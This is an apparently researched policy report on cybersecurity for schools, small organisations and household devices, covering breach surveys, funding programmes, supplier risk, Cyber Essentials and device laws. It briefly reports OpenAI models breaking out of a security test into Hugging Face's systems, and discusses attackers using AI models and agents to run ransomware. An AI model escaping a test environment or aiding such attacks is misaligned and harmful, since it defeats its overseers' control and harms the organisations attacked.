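The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), has the fullest British figures. It covered 273 primary and 222 secondary schools between August and December 2025.

| | Primary schools | Secondary schools | All businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 49% | 73% | 43% |
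| Up-to-date malware protection | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| A second login step on some systems | 89% | 86% | 47% |
| Backups in the cloud | 86% | 90% | 74% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 45% | 62% | 34% |
| Reviewed the security risks of direct suppliers | 42% | 47% | 15% |
| Outside provider manages security | 77% | 54% | 48% |

The first row sounds worse than it is because a phishing email counts as an attack. Of the schools that had identified an incident, 13% of primaries and 20% of secondaries reported harm to their systems, or about 6% of all primary schools and 15% of all secondary schools. Ransomware was rarer, with about ten cases among the 222 secondary schools surveyed and none among the primaries. But the share of secondary schools reporting any incident rose from 60% to 73% in a year, which DSIT considers statistically significant. The survey misses attacks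 that nobody noticed, and it ended months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Schools do better than businesses on every defence in the table. This is some evidence against the idea that schools are weak targets, but the comparison favours them because most businesses are tiny. The answers are also schools' own descriptions of their rules, which can differ a good deal from what happens on the network. A school can truthfully report malware protection while one forgotten machine has none, and the 3AM affiliate needed only one unprotected machine. It can also have a backup but store the password where an intruder will find it. Of the defences in the table, schools do worst at checking their suppliers, and the PowerSchool theft came through a supplier. Their next weakest point is slow patching, which has not been shown to have contributed to either incident.

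Staff are another weak point. One school group in DSIT's follow-up interviews sends its employees fake phishing emails, and the share who fell for them had been going down. Then the group tried a convincing message about payroll changes, the kind an AI model can write for every school in the country, and the share jumped from 5% to 17%.

Several interviewees described working more or less alone, though DSIT gives no count of technicians. "Cyber security as such in the school is me," said an interviewee at a primary school. A university employee whose team had shrunk from five people to one knew more patching was necessary but had nobody to do it. Most interviewees wanted to do more but lacked the money or the people.

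American figures are similar, though less detailed. Slightly over half of schools or districts had a cybersecurity incident in the past year, and for about a third it affected operations (Merod, 2026, *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year*). The figures come from a survey by the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that monitors networks for public bodies. In the survey, 83% said they used a second login step. Among the schools and districts whose networks it monitors, 13% had a password or other credential stolen or exposed.

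Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup* puts the average ransom demand in education at $464,000 in 2025, down a third from $694,000 the year before, and suggests that attackers may be scaling up. That would fit the argument that cheaper attacks make smaller victims worthwhile, but a one-year change in demands is weak evidence for it. Sophos' *State of Ransomware in Education 2026* (2026), which covers 131 school-level organisations hit by ransomware, found, however, that recovery costs had gone up.

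### What public money bought

In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, adopted a three-year, $200 million pilot programme for schools and libraries. The money would pay for protections such as advanced firewalls and anti-virus software, and a district would receive at least $15,000, according to *FCC Pilot Program to Help Schools Fight 'Real and Growing' Cyberattacks* (Klein, 2024). The FCC (2024) also wanted data on which services and equipment help schools most.

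THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024) counts 2,734 applications for a total of $3.7 billion, or about $1.35 million each. The budget could cover about 5% of the total. THE Journal's *FCC Cybersecurity Pilot Participants Selected* (2025) lists the 707 participants the FCC chose in January 2025: 645 schools and districts, 50 libraries and 12 consortia. An equal split of the budget would give each participant about $283,000.

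The first funding decisions did not come until 17 December 2025, eighteen months after the FCC adopted the programme, according to *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026), a newsletter from USAC, the programme's administrator. A second round followed on 28 January 2026. Harrington, in *Second Wave of E-rate Cyber Pilot Decisions*, puts the total at that point at $28.1 million, or 14% of the budget, for 191 applicants. The average award in the second round was $190,948, which would be about $38 per pupil in a hypothetical district of 5,000 pupils.

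These commitments to pay don't yet show whether the schools suffered fewer or milder attacks. The FCC could find out by comparing participants with the roughly 2,000 applicants it turned away, but only if it also collects incident figures from those applicants. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because the FCC didn't choose participants at random.

While the pilot was getting started, the federal government withdrew funding from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local bodies about current attacks and helps them respond. In March 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut about $10 million a year from the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC. CISA's agreement to support MS-ISAC ended that September. MS-ISAC moved to paid membership, although Merod, writing in October 2026, still describes some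 of its services to schools as free.

In the 2025–26 school year, 1,764 school organisations still used at least one MS-ISAC service. Together they had more than 11,600 incidents that needed escalation and a response, an average of between six and seven each. It isn't clear from these figures how many schools left after the cuts or what happened to them. Even so, the cut looks like a poor saving, because a school with one technician can't watch its network at night, while a shared centre can watch many networks with one team. A district that spends its FCC grant on a firewall still needs somebody to respond when the firewall raises an alarm.

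### Hardening each school or its few suppliers

The PowerSchool thief never had to enter a school's network, so better firewalls in every district would not have stopped the theft. The supplier could have protected thousands of schools at once by requiring a second login step on one portal. Other large thefts were also from suppliers. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, October 2026) reported a theft from Educational Testing Service, which runs California's compulsory school tests, so families in well-protected school districts were no safer than others.

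The cost per school can be very low. Suppose PowerSchool had to spend an extra $18 million a year on security. That would be $1,000 a year for each of its 18,000 customers, or about 29 cents for each person in its records. Unlike an FCC award, this spending would leave the school's own machines unchanged.

A supplier also needs much better security than a school does. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *V* > *c*, the gain *V* is far larger when one break-in opens thousands of databases. If the records could earn an attacker $20 million, spending $1 million on a 10% chance of success would be profitable on average. Nobody would spend that much to get into one school. Comparitech traces the three largest education breaches of 2025 to a zero-day in Oracle's business software, which the criminal group Clop exploited. Depending on a few suppliers exposes schools' data to attackers who would never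 have targeted the schools individually.

Schools are badly placed to make suppliers improve their security. After the PowerSchool theft, the Ontario and Alberta commissioners found that schools' contracts lacked security terms and that schools had no effective way to check what the company did. Lerners' *IPC Rules*, a law firm's summary, adds that each body had contracted with PowerSchool separately, so the agreements were inconsistent and some were out of date. One British primary school employee said of suppliers in a DSIT interview, "I don't ask them to have anything except a pleasant telephone manner." In the DSIT survey, 21% of primary schools said that security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from large or established companies, but PowerSchool was both large and established.

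The commissioners still held the schools responsible. CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) quotes a report in which Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, wrote that an institution can outsource some of its work but not its accountability. This view has some merit, because schools did control one useful setting. Many had left remote maintenance permanently switched on, and the thief got in through it. A school that switched it on only for repairs would probably have kept its records safe, even if PowerSchool's passwords were compromised. But this defence requires thousands of schools to understand an obscure setting, whereas PowerSchool could add a second login step on its own.

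The commissioners partly recognise the problem in Alberta OIPC's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025), where they ask both provincial governments to use their purchasing power on schools' behalf and to help them assess suppliers' security. That seems more promising than asking each school to renegotiate, because a supplier will respond if a government that buys for every school in a province refuses a product without a second login step.

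Regulators can also act directly against the supplier, though perhaps slowly. In June 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Illuminate, another school software company, to improve its security and limit how long it keeps data, according to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026). The breach behind the order had exposed 10.1 million students' data more than four years earlier. The retention limit is sensible because a thief can't copy records that the company has already deleted. Varian's analysis of liability also supports acting against the supplier, because PowerSchool could have prevented the loss far more cheaply than its customers could.

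Supplier rules would probably not have helped much against 3AM, though it isn't known how the affiliate got in, because the damage came from stored passwords and an unprotected machine inside the schools. But the person best placed to fix such weaknesses often works outside the school. Outside providers manage security for 77% of British primary schools, and in Northern Ireland a central service supplies IT to schools. A provider that learns to separate administrator accounts for one client can do it for all of them. It also has to keep its clients' systems separate, or an intruder will be able to move between schools that previously had no connection.

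There is a strong case for securing suppliers first to prevent the theft of school records. Protecting a school from ransomware still requires work on its own network, which a district or shared provider can usually do better than a lone technician.

### What restricting AI would have changed

Restricting AI users could have done almost nothing to stop the PowerSchool theft, because the thief logged in through a web page and copied data. CrowdStrike's fact sheet doesn't say how the thief got the password. An AI model could conceivably have helped with that, but people were stealing passwords long before AI models could write.

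Whether an AI developer could have intervened in the 3AM attack depends on the affiliate's model, which is unknown. If it was a closed model, its developer had a chance to refuse the requests or ban the account. But the requests would have been hard to judge, because school technicians have legitimate reasons to link domains and fix failed commands, and the stolen administrator passwords would have made the work look even more ordinary. A developer who saw the whole sequence, including the theft of backup passwords and the attempt to remove security software, would have had a better chance of recognising the attack. If the affiliate ran an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody could have blocked its use during the attack.

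Losing the model would probably have delayed this attacker by hours at most. The nine retries took 40 to 101 seconds each, or 6 to 15 minutes in total. The commands that Baciu attributes to a person came two to sixteen minutes apart, and at that pace the retries would have taken between 18 minutes and nearly two and a half hours. This estimate is rough and covers only one part of the attack. Complicated rewrites would take a person longer than those simple commands, and the model may have saved more time when the attacker linked the domains. But the attack lasted nine days, and the Bitdefender researchers concluded that nothing in it needed skill or money that these attackers didn't already have. The time saved matters more to a criminal who attacks many schools, because it accumulates with each attack.

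Restricting AI users could achieve more against attacks in which AI does more of the work. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) describes an earlier case, Jadepuffer, in which people chose the victim, supplied the infrastructure and started an AI agent that handled much of the attack. The security company NCC Group warned that such tools could lower the skill needed for ransomware. An unskilled criminal who lost access to the model might have to give up, while the 3AM affiliate could have carried on by hand.

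Schools would lose little if AI companies restricted hacking abilities, because few of them use AI for defence. Some primary schools told DSIT's interviewers that they lacked the resources to run AI security tools, or that they hoped their IT provider was using them. Universities are further ahead, and one has an automated routine that can block a suspicious account, end its sessions and change its password without waiting for staff. Schools could use the same protection when no technician is working, and it doesn't require a model with hacking abilities.

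## Baseline security for small organisations: Cyber Essentials and free government help

Many schools can turn to a district or a shared IT provider for help, but a dentist's surgery, a food bank or a rural water utility often has nobody. Governments have tried to help such organisations by publishing a short list of basic security measures that anybody can adopt and by offering free help in carrying them out. Britain introduced its list, Cyber Essentials, in 2014. There is now a good deal of evidence about it, though some of it is weaker than ministers suggest.

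### Five controls and a certificate

The scheme grew out of attacks on large organisations. Government specialists investigated several of these and found capable attackers using ordinary techniques. One or more of five measures would have stopped them, according to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. (Anne W, an official who signs with an initial, works for the National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, which owns the scheme.) The five measures, known as controls, are:

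- **firewalls**, which block connections from the internet that the organisation doesn't need
- **secure configuration**, such as changing default passwords and switching off unused features
- **security update management**, which mostly means installing patches
- **user access control**, which gives each person an account that opens only what the job requires, and adds a second login step
- **malware protection**, which stops known malicious programs from running

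Certificates come in two levels. For the basic one, an organisation pays a fee and fills in an online questionnaire, which a board member signs and an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's machines. Certificates last a year and include £25,000 of cyber insurance for eligible organisations (CyberSmart, *Insurance Cover*).

The tests at the Plus level may catch an unprotected machine like the one the 3AM affiliate used. But a certificate may cover only part of an organisation. Under the rules for April 2026 in *Important Update* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, applicants have to describe what they have left out. IASME doesn't publish the description, so a customer can't tell from the certificate what the assessor didn't check.

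*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 45 real breaches from a security provider's reports and marks where a control could have stopped each one. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an attacker was further inside, the victim often also needed backups, monitoring or better-trained staff, which the five controls don't cover. The researchers knew how each attack had unfolded, which makes the right defence easier to spot, but their finding fits the nine-day 3AM attack. According to the consultancy GRC Solutions, the 2026 version of the scheme recommends backups and puts more emphasis on the second login step.

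### Where the 92% figure comes from

British ministers often say that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely than others to claim on their cyber insurance. At the scheme's tenth anniversary, the minister Feryal Clark said that "Cyber Essentials is working", as quoted in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Anne W traces the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate.

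Earlier figures were lower. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* gave 60% for small and medium-sized firms. A year later the NCSC reported 80%, in a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. The public statements give only the percentage, without the number of policies and claims needed to check it.

The government can't check it either. When a member of parliament asked how many payouts the insurance makes each year, the government replied that it did not hold this information because the policy is a commercial arrangement, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. In December 2025 another minister cited the 92% again, in an answer on the same site, but conceded that the government has no data on whether certificate holders had reported an incident in the past year.

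The main problem with the comparison is selection bias. Careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would make fewer claims even without one. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If nine in ten certificate holders are careful, compared with two in ten other firms, then 1.9% of holders and 8.2% of other firms make a claim. Holders are then 77% less likely to claim, simply because more of them were careful to begin with.

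It is harder to explain all of the 92% this way. In the example, the figure would be only 90% even if every careful firm held a certificate and no careless firm did. The certificate probably does some good, but we can't tell how much from the figure. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For instance, a firm may have bought its own insurance because it expected trouble.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, doesn't show whether the scheme prevents attacks. The consultants didn't count successful attacks because they thought these were too infrequent and victims too reluctant to disclose them. Instead, they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the organisations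 without certificates were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait thinks those organisations were overconfident, but the holders may be too.

The holders also rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If the answers are accurate, they suggest that the scheme mostly attracts organisations that would have largely adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait suspects that some respondents rated themselves too highly. One large company said in an interview that without Cyber Essentials it would not have noticed 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of manufacturer support.

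Pye Tait also cites a 2015 laboratory study in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 known flaws. Badva and colleagues count 131 of the 200 as fully mitigated, so the 99% presumably includes partial protection. The study sampled its flaws from a public list, whereas criminals choose the ones that suit them.

The insurer could publish a fairer comparison by looking only at organisations that were required to have a certificate. About 29% of certificates in the year to June 2026 went to organisations that needed one for a contract, a regulator, an insurer or a grant, and these organisations had less choice about applying. If they also make far fewer claims than similar firms without certificates, more of the difference is probably due to the scheme.

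### How few small firms take part

Organisations earned 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, up by a fifth, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). CyberSmart, a security company with a commercial interest in the scheme, compares the government's certificate counts with the number of British businesses with employees. The last column below multiplies each share by 92% to estimate the largest fall in claims the scheme could have caused, assuming that it caused the whole 92% reduction and that holders would otherwise have claimed at the average rate.

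| Employees | Share with a certificate | Share with Plus | Largest possible fall in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 51.6% | 25.8% | 47% |
| 50 to 249 | 23.8% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 10 to 49 | 7.4% | 2.2% | 7% |
| Under 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1% |

The true shares are probably a little lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some certificates go to charities and public bodies. The argument over the 92% matters little for the smallest firms, because so few of them are certified. A measure that prevented only a fifth of claims at the firms that adopted it, but reached half of the smallest firms, would prevent 10% of all their claims, several times more than Cyber Essentials can at its current size.

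Uptake among the smallest firms grew by 23% in the latest year. At that rate, it would take about nine more years to reach 10%. Some firms follow the advice without applying for a certificate. In a 2023 government survey that Pye Tait cites, 20% of businesses reported having all five controls in place, though nobody had verified this.

Government contracts that require a certificate have driven much of the growth, and ministers want large companies to require one from their suppliers too. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, told The Record in 2024 that uptake was too low to judge whether the scheme was worth the money. He thought the government had relied too much on incentives, but doubted that making certificates compulsory would justify the cost of enforcement. Varian's weakest-link model supports compulsion more strongly for a small supplier that can expose its customers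 than for a shop whose failure would hurt mainly its owner.

### Second login steps and other single measures

Evidence on single measures can help a small organisation decide where to start. The second login step, or multi-factor authentication, has the strongest results. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Microsoft can't count every hijacked account, because many victims change their password and tell nobody, so specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions by hand. The researchers extrapolated from this sample with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported conditions. They estimate that attackers hijacked 1.0071% of accounts without a second step and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.2%.

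Selection bias may have inflated this result too, since organisations that switch on the second step are likely to be more careful in general. A separate test avoids most of this problem. The researchers found 7,861 accounts that had a second step and that attackers had tried to enter with a leaked password. The second step stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for an authenticator app. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes the app.

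The protection may be weaker against attacks that AI makes easier. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. An attacker who used AI to switch from mass phishing to targeted attacks would get through 24% of the time instead of 4%, if those rates still hold.

Whole organisations seem to benefit less than single accounts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, includes figures from the insurance broker Marsh, which asked clients about eleven security measures and compared their answers with their insurance claims. A higher number in the table means a larger reduction in claims.

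| Measure | Marsh's figure |
|---|---|
| "Hardening techniques", such as closing unused connections | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Second login step | 1.44 |

The second login step ranked last of the eleven. The review suggests this could be because organisations often introduce it unevenly, or because Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers.

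Leaving even a few accounts without a second step can greatly increase the risk. Suppose an organisation has 100 accounts, Microsoft's rates apply, and attackers hijack accounts independently of one another. The chance of losing at least one account is about 64% if none has a second step and 0.8% if all do. If ten accounts are left out, it is 10%, and nearly all of that risk comes from those ten. A forgotten account may also be the most valuable, like the support account in the PowerSchool theft.

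Marsh compared one measure at a time, so its figures partly reflect how careful each client was in other ways. The same problem appears in another insurance-related study in the review, where 69% of ransomware victims with a second login step paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without one. A second login step doesn't help restore files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run organisation.

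Across the studies, the two most effective measures were patching quickly and reducing the number of systems an attacker can reach. The statistics are weak, but both measures also make technical sense, which is a reason to trust them. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. This suggests that certification was useful to the company that discovered its 500 ageing machines.

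The review concludes that how an organisation carries out a measure matters more than whether it has the measure, so rules requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk much. This criticism applies more to the basic Cyber Essentials questionnaire than to Plus, where an assessor tests the machines. The finding is also a problem for weak targets, because they lack the staff for the continual work of patching and configuration.

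Suppliers can handle some security for small organisations. Meyer and colleagues want login providers to switch on the second login step by default, which would protect organisations that never make a decision about security. Cloud email may also help, because the provider maintains and patches the server instead of the organisation. The insurer At-Bay recorded a claim rate of 0.19% among firms with their own Microsoft email server, 0.14% among users of Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% among users of Google's. Some of this difference may reflect which firms choose each service.

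### Warnings, volunteers and shared teams

Government agencies can also find weaknesses for organisations. In the United States, CISA offers free scans of internet-facing systems to organisations that sign up, and reports any flaws it finds. It also warns organisations when it has signs that a ransomware attack is under way but the attacker has not yet locked any files. Britain's NCSC offers Early Warning, which alerts organisations to attacks, flaws and connections left open to the internet.

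Software can do much of this work, so adding one more small organisation costs little. But the number of organisations that act on a warning is a better measure of these services than the number of warnings sent. A utility without technical staff may need someone to help it act on an emailed warning.

Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, argues that free tools and AI credits will not be enough for organisations like these. Cleaveland runs a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and chairs a consortium of university clinics, in which students help local organisations with their security. The name Project Kaleidoscope, for a swarm of butterflies, is a reply to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It stands for a proposal to expand several kinds of existing help:

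- university clinics and volunteer corps, such as those that Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio run
- regional security centres, which give public bodies in Arizona, Texas, Oregon and other states continuing support for free
- local networks that connect volunteers, shared services and government programmes

Cleaveland's best evidence is a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as utilities working alone. The gain could be large or small, depending on how many utilities finish without a coach. If only 5% do, 85% would still not finish with one. Utilities that complete the programme also may not suffer fewer attacks. But the result suggests that a lack of help, and not just of information, holds small organisations back.

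Volunteer programmes also struggle to reach enough organisations. Cleaveland counts thousands of volunteers but millions of community organisations that need help. If 5,000 volunteers each took four organisations through a programme every year, they would help 20,000, or 1% of two million. Wide coverage does seem possible within one state, since Indiana's CyberTrack programme, which works with school districts, libraries and local governments, has reached most of the state's counties.

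Regional centres look easier to expand than volunteering. Like MS-ISAC, they share one paid team among many organisations, and the team can keep helping them after the first visit. Cleaveland suggests that AI companies give such centres early access to defensive models. A centre could then check the problems a model finds and fix them for clients that would never use the model themselves.

### The August 2026 open letter

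On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Their letter (OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*) describes a "limited window" in which defenders can use AI to fix old weaknesses before attacks become much more widespread and sophisticated. This window resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, but the signatories want to use the time and do not propose to lengthen it.

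Most of their proposals are for hardening. They want governments to fund security at essential services that lack staff or money, and to expand trusted access, which gives vetted defenders AI capabilities withheld from the public. They ask AI companies to provide models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and security companies to help critical services install the tools and check that the fixes work. Much of this overlaps with Cleaveland's proposal.

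The letter also calls on every organisation to treat security as an emergency that comes before everything except critical operations. A small clinic, unlike a large bank, has no staff to reassign to this work, so its part of the plan depends on others providing the promised support.

None of the signatories promised it in the letter. Their warning may well be right, but signing it committed them to very little. TechInformed, which counted more than 150 signatories, found no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money, and no indication of which signatories would provide what. Some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sold. The warning came a day after OpenAI published its full report on an incident in July, when its models broke out of a security test and into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

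The British government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which DSIT (2026) invited firms to take in May, is more specific. According to CyberSmart, signatories agree to make their boards responsible for security, join Early Warning, check which of their suppliers have Cyber Essentials, and require certification where the risk justifies it. Outsiders can ask whether a company has done these things. If the pledge works, certification should rise among small suppliers. Organisations obtained 3,187 new certificates between April and June 2026, not counting renewals. Six months at that pace would add about 6,400 certificates, while about 1.37 million British businesses with employees have none.

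## Consumer devices: security laws and the infected devices already in homes

Few households will run a security programme, so governments have tried to protect them mainly by regulating device makers. Consumer IoT ("Internet of Things") means internet-connected household products such as cameras, routers and TV boxes. Criminals who break into one usually add it to a botnet, a network of infected devices that an attacker controls, and use the botnet to attack somebody else, so the owner has little reason to pay for better security.

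### How Mirai spread

In September 2016 a botnet called Mirai flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second. It was one of the largest attacks of its kind on record. Mirai later overwhelmed the French hosting company OVH and the American company Dyn, which helped browsers find many large websites. The traffic came from hundreds of thousands of small devices that could each send only a little.

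Manufacturers at the time often gave every unit of a model the same username and password. Many owners never changed them, and on some devices they couldn't. An infected device searched the internet for others that accepted logins and tried a list of well-known factory passwords on them. When a password worked, that device joined the botnet and started searching too. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that researchers linked Mirai's passwords to 84 devices or manufacturers.

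The bank customer who used her dog's name as a password was fairly safe because other people were careless in different ways. Owners of the same camera lacked that protection because the factory had made the same mistake for all of them. Trying another camera took the attacker almost no effort, and breaking in didn't require knowing anything about the owner.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai infections for seven months. The botnet grew from 200,000 to 300,000 devices at the end of September 2016 to about 600,000 at the end of November, then shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Its source code became public early on, and other criminals used it to build variants that competed for the same devices. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that by 2018 the variants mostly got in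 through the web pages where owners log in to their devices. It also traced nearly 88% of infected internet addresses to home broadband networks.

### What the laws require

California's SB-327, in force since January 2020, requires manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features. For a device that people can log in to from outside the home network, the law accepts either a different password on every unit or a requirement that the owner set a new one before first use. It otherwise leaves "reasonable" fairly open and doesn't specifically require manufacturers to supply updates. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general and district attorneys, can enforce the law, so an owner whose camera is hijacked for a botnet can't sue under it.

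Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI) has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It gives manufacturers three security duties:

- give each unit its own password or let the owner choose one
- publish a contact for people who find a security flaw, and say when they can expect a reply
- publish the minimum period during which the product will receive security updates

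The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the Act. It can stop sales, order a recall and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose how long they will provide updates but sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer that clearly promises only six months of updates can comply.

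The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers software as well as devices, and became law on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties start, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They will also have to supply free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

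Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

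Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) points out that the reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027. If criminals are exploiting a camera from 2020, the manufacturer therefore has to report it, but the Act's update rules generally don't require it to fix the camera. Reporting could still help because authorities can warn owners or ask internet providers to look for infected units.

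German industry has asked the European Commission to postpone the Act. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes an app developer who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy" and objects that the five-year period restarts whenever somebody buys a particular version of an app. The Commission still lists 11 December 2027 as the date for full application.

The complaint about timing has some merit. Technical standards tell manufacturers how to meet a law's general requirements, and the first one for this Act appeared only on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles for designing and maintaining a product, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are being developed, including detailed ones for particular kinds of product. Some are due on 30 October 2027, according to the Commission's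 timeline, six weeks before the main duties begin. A large manufacturer can follow the drafts, but a small one may have to redesign its product before knowing exactly what the relevant standard requires.

### The delayed American label

The United States has no comparable federal law for home devices but is planning a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. A shopper could scan its QR code to see how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set up the device safely. That would help buyers who can't otherwise judge a product's security before they pay for it.

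The FCC created the programme in March 2024, but no labelled products have reached shoppers yet. It chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the work, then paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's testing sites in China and joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions withdrew that December. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) named a replacement, the ioXt Alliance.

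On 27 October 2026 the FCC proposed that manufacturers renew a product's certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) adds that the agency may check baby monitors, security cameras and children's products more often. The public can comment until 23 December. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year.

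A voluntary label may do more to protect privacy than to prevent botnets, because its effect depends on what buyers care about. Parents will probably pay more for a baby monitor that strangers can't watch through. They have much less reason to pay more for a TV box that can't be used to attack a website in another country, even if they can see from the label which box is safer.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Default passwords | Security updates |
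|---|---|---|---|
| SB-327 (California) | In force since January 2020 | Unique, or set by the owner, for devices with remote login | No specific duty |
| PSTI Act (UK) | In force since April 2024 | Unique, or set by the owner | Manufacturer must publish how long they last |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Reporting duty in force, main duties from December 2027 | Secure default settings | Free, normally for at least five years |
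| Cyber Trust Mark (US) | Rules still under discussion | Voluntary standard | Label links to the promised support period |

### Little evidence that the laws reduced infections

No published study seems to isolate the effect of any of these laws on infections. There is also little public evidence about enforcement, so the size of the maximum fines is weak evidence of how much manufacturers fear them.

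A simple count of infected devices before and after a security law can't isolate the law's effect. Botnets also grow and shrink because criminals lose control of their servers, rivals take over devices, and owners switch devices off. Mirai lost about five sixths of its devices between November 2016 and February 2017, about three years before SB-327 took effect. If the law had taken effect that winter, someone would probably have credited it with the fall.

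Comparing countries is better, but a law in one place can change the devices sold in another. A manufacturer that gives each camera a unique password for California will probably sell the same camera in Texas, because two production lines cost more than one. If infections then fall in both states, comparing them will make the law look useless. Rules made in California or the European Union could also protect households in countries without such laws. This matters for Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, which accounted for 41.5% of Mirai infections in the research that eSecurity Planet describes. But the laws give manufacturers that sell only in unregulated markets no reason to make their devices more secure.

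A more convincing test would follow individual models over time. Researchers could compare units of the same product line from before and after a law, in the same homes and under the same attacks. Long records of infections already exist. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* uses more than four years of data on Mirai-like infections, collected by monitoring unused internet addresses that should receive only stray or malicious traffic. The paper examines what internet providers did about the infections, but similar records could show whether newer devices get infected less often.

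Compliance with parts of the British Act is easier to measure than the Act's effect. Anyone can check a manufacturer's website for the security contact and update period that the Act requires. Checking whether devices share a default password means buying at least two units of each model. A survey of websites would therefore cover only the two duties that do least to directly stop an attack like Mirai.

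The password rules should still help, because Mirai relied on one password working on many units, which unique passwords prevent. The rules can't stop an attacker who finds a flaw that lets anyone skip the login, and they don't change devices that people already own.

### How long the old devices last

Suppose a country has a million home cameras, all with shared default passwords. Each camera lasts exactly eight years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace every camera that fails, so they buy 125,000 a year. When a password law takes effect, all million cameras are still vulnerable. The table shows how many vulnerable cameras remain if all new cameras comply, and if one in five doesn't, perhaps because it comes from an overseas seller that ignores the law.

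| Years after the law | Vulnerable cameras if all new ones comply | Vulnerable cameras if one in five new ones doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 200,000 |

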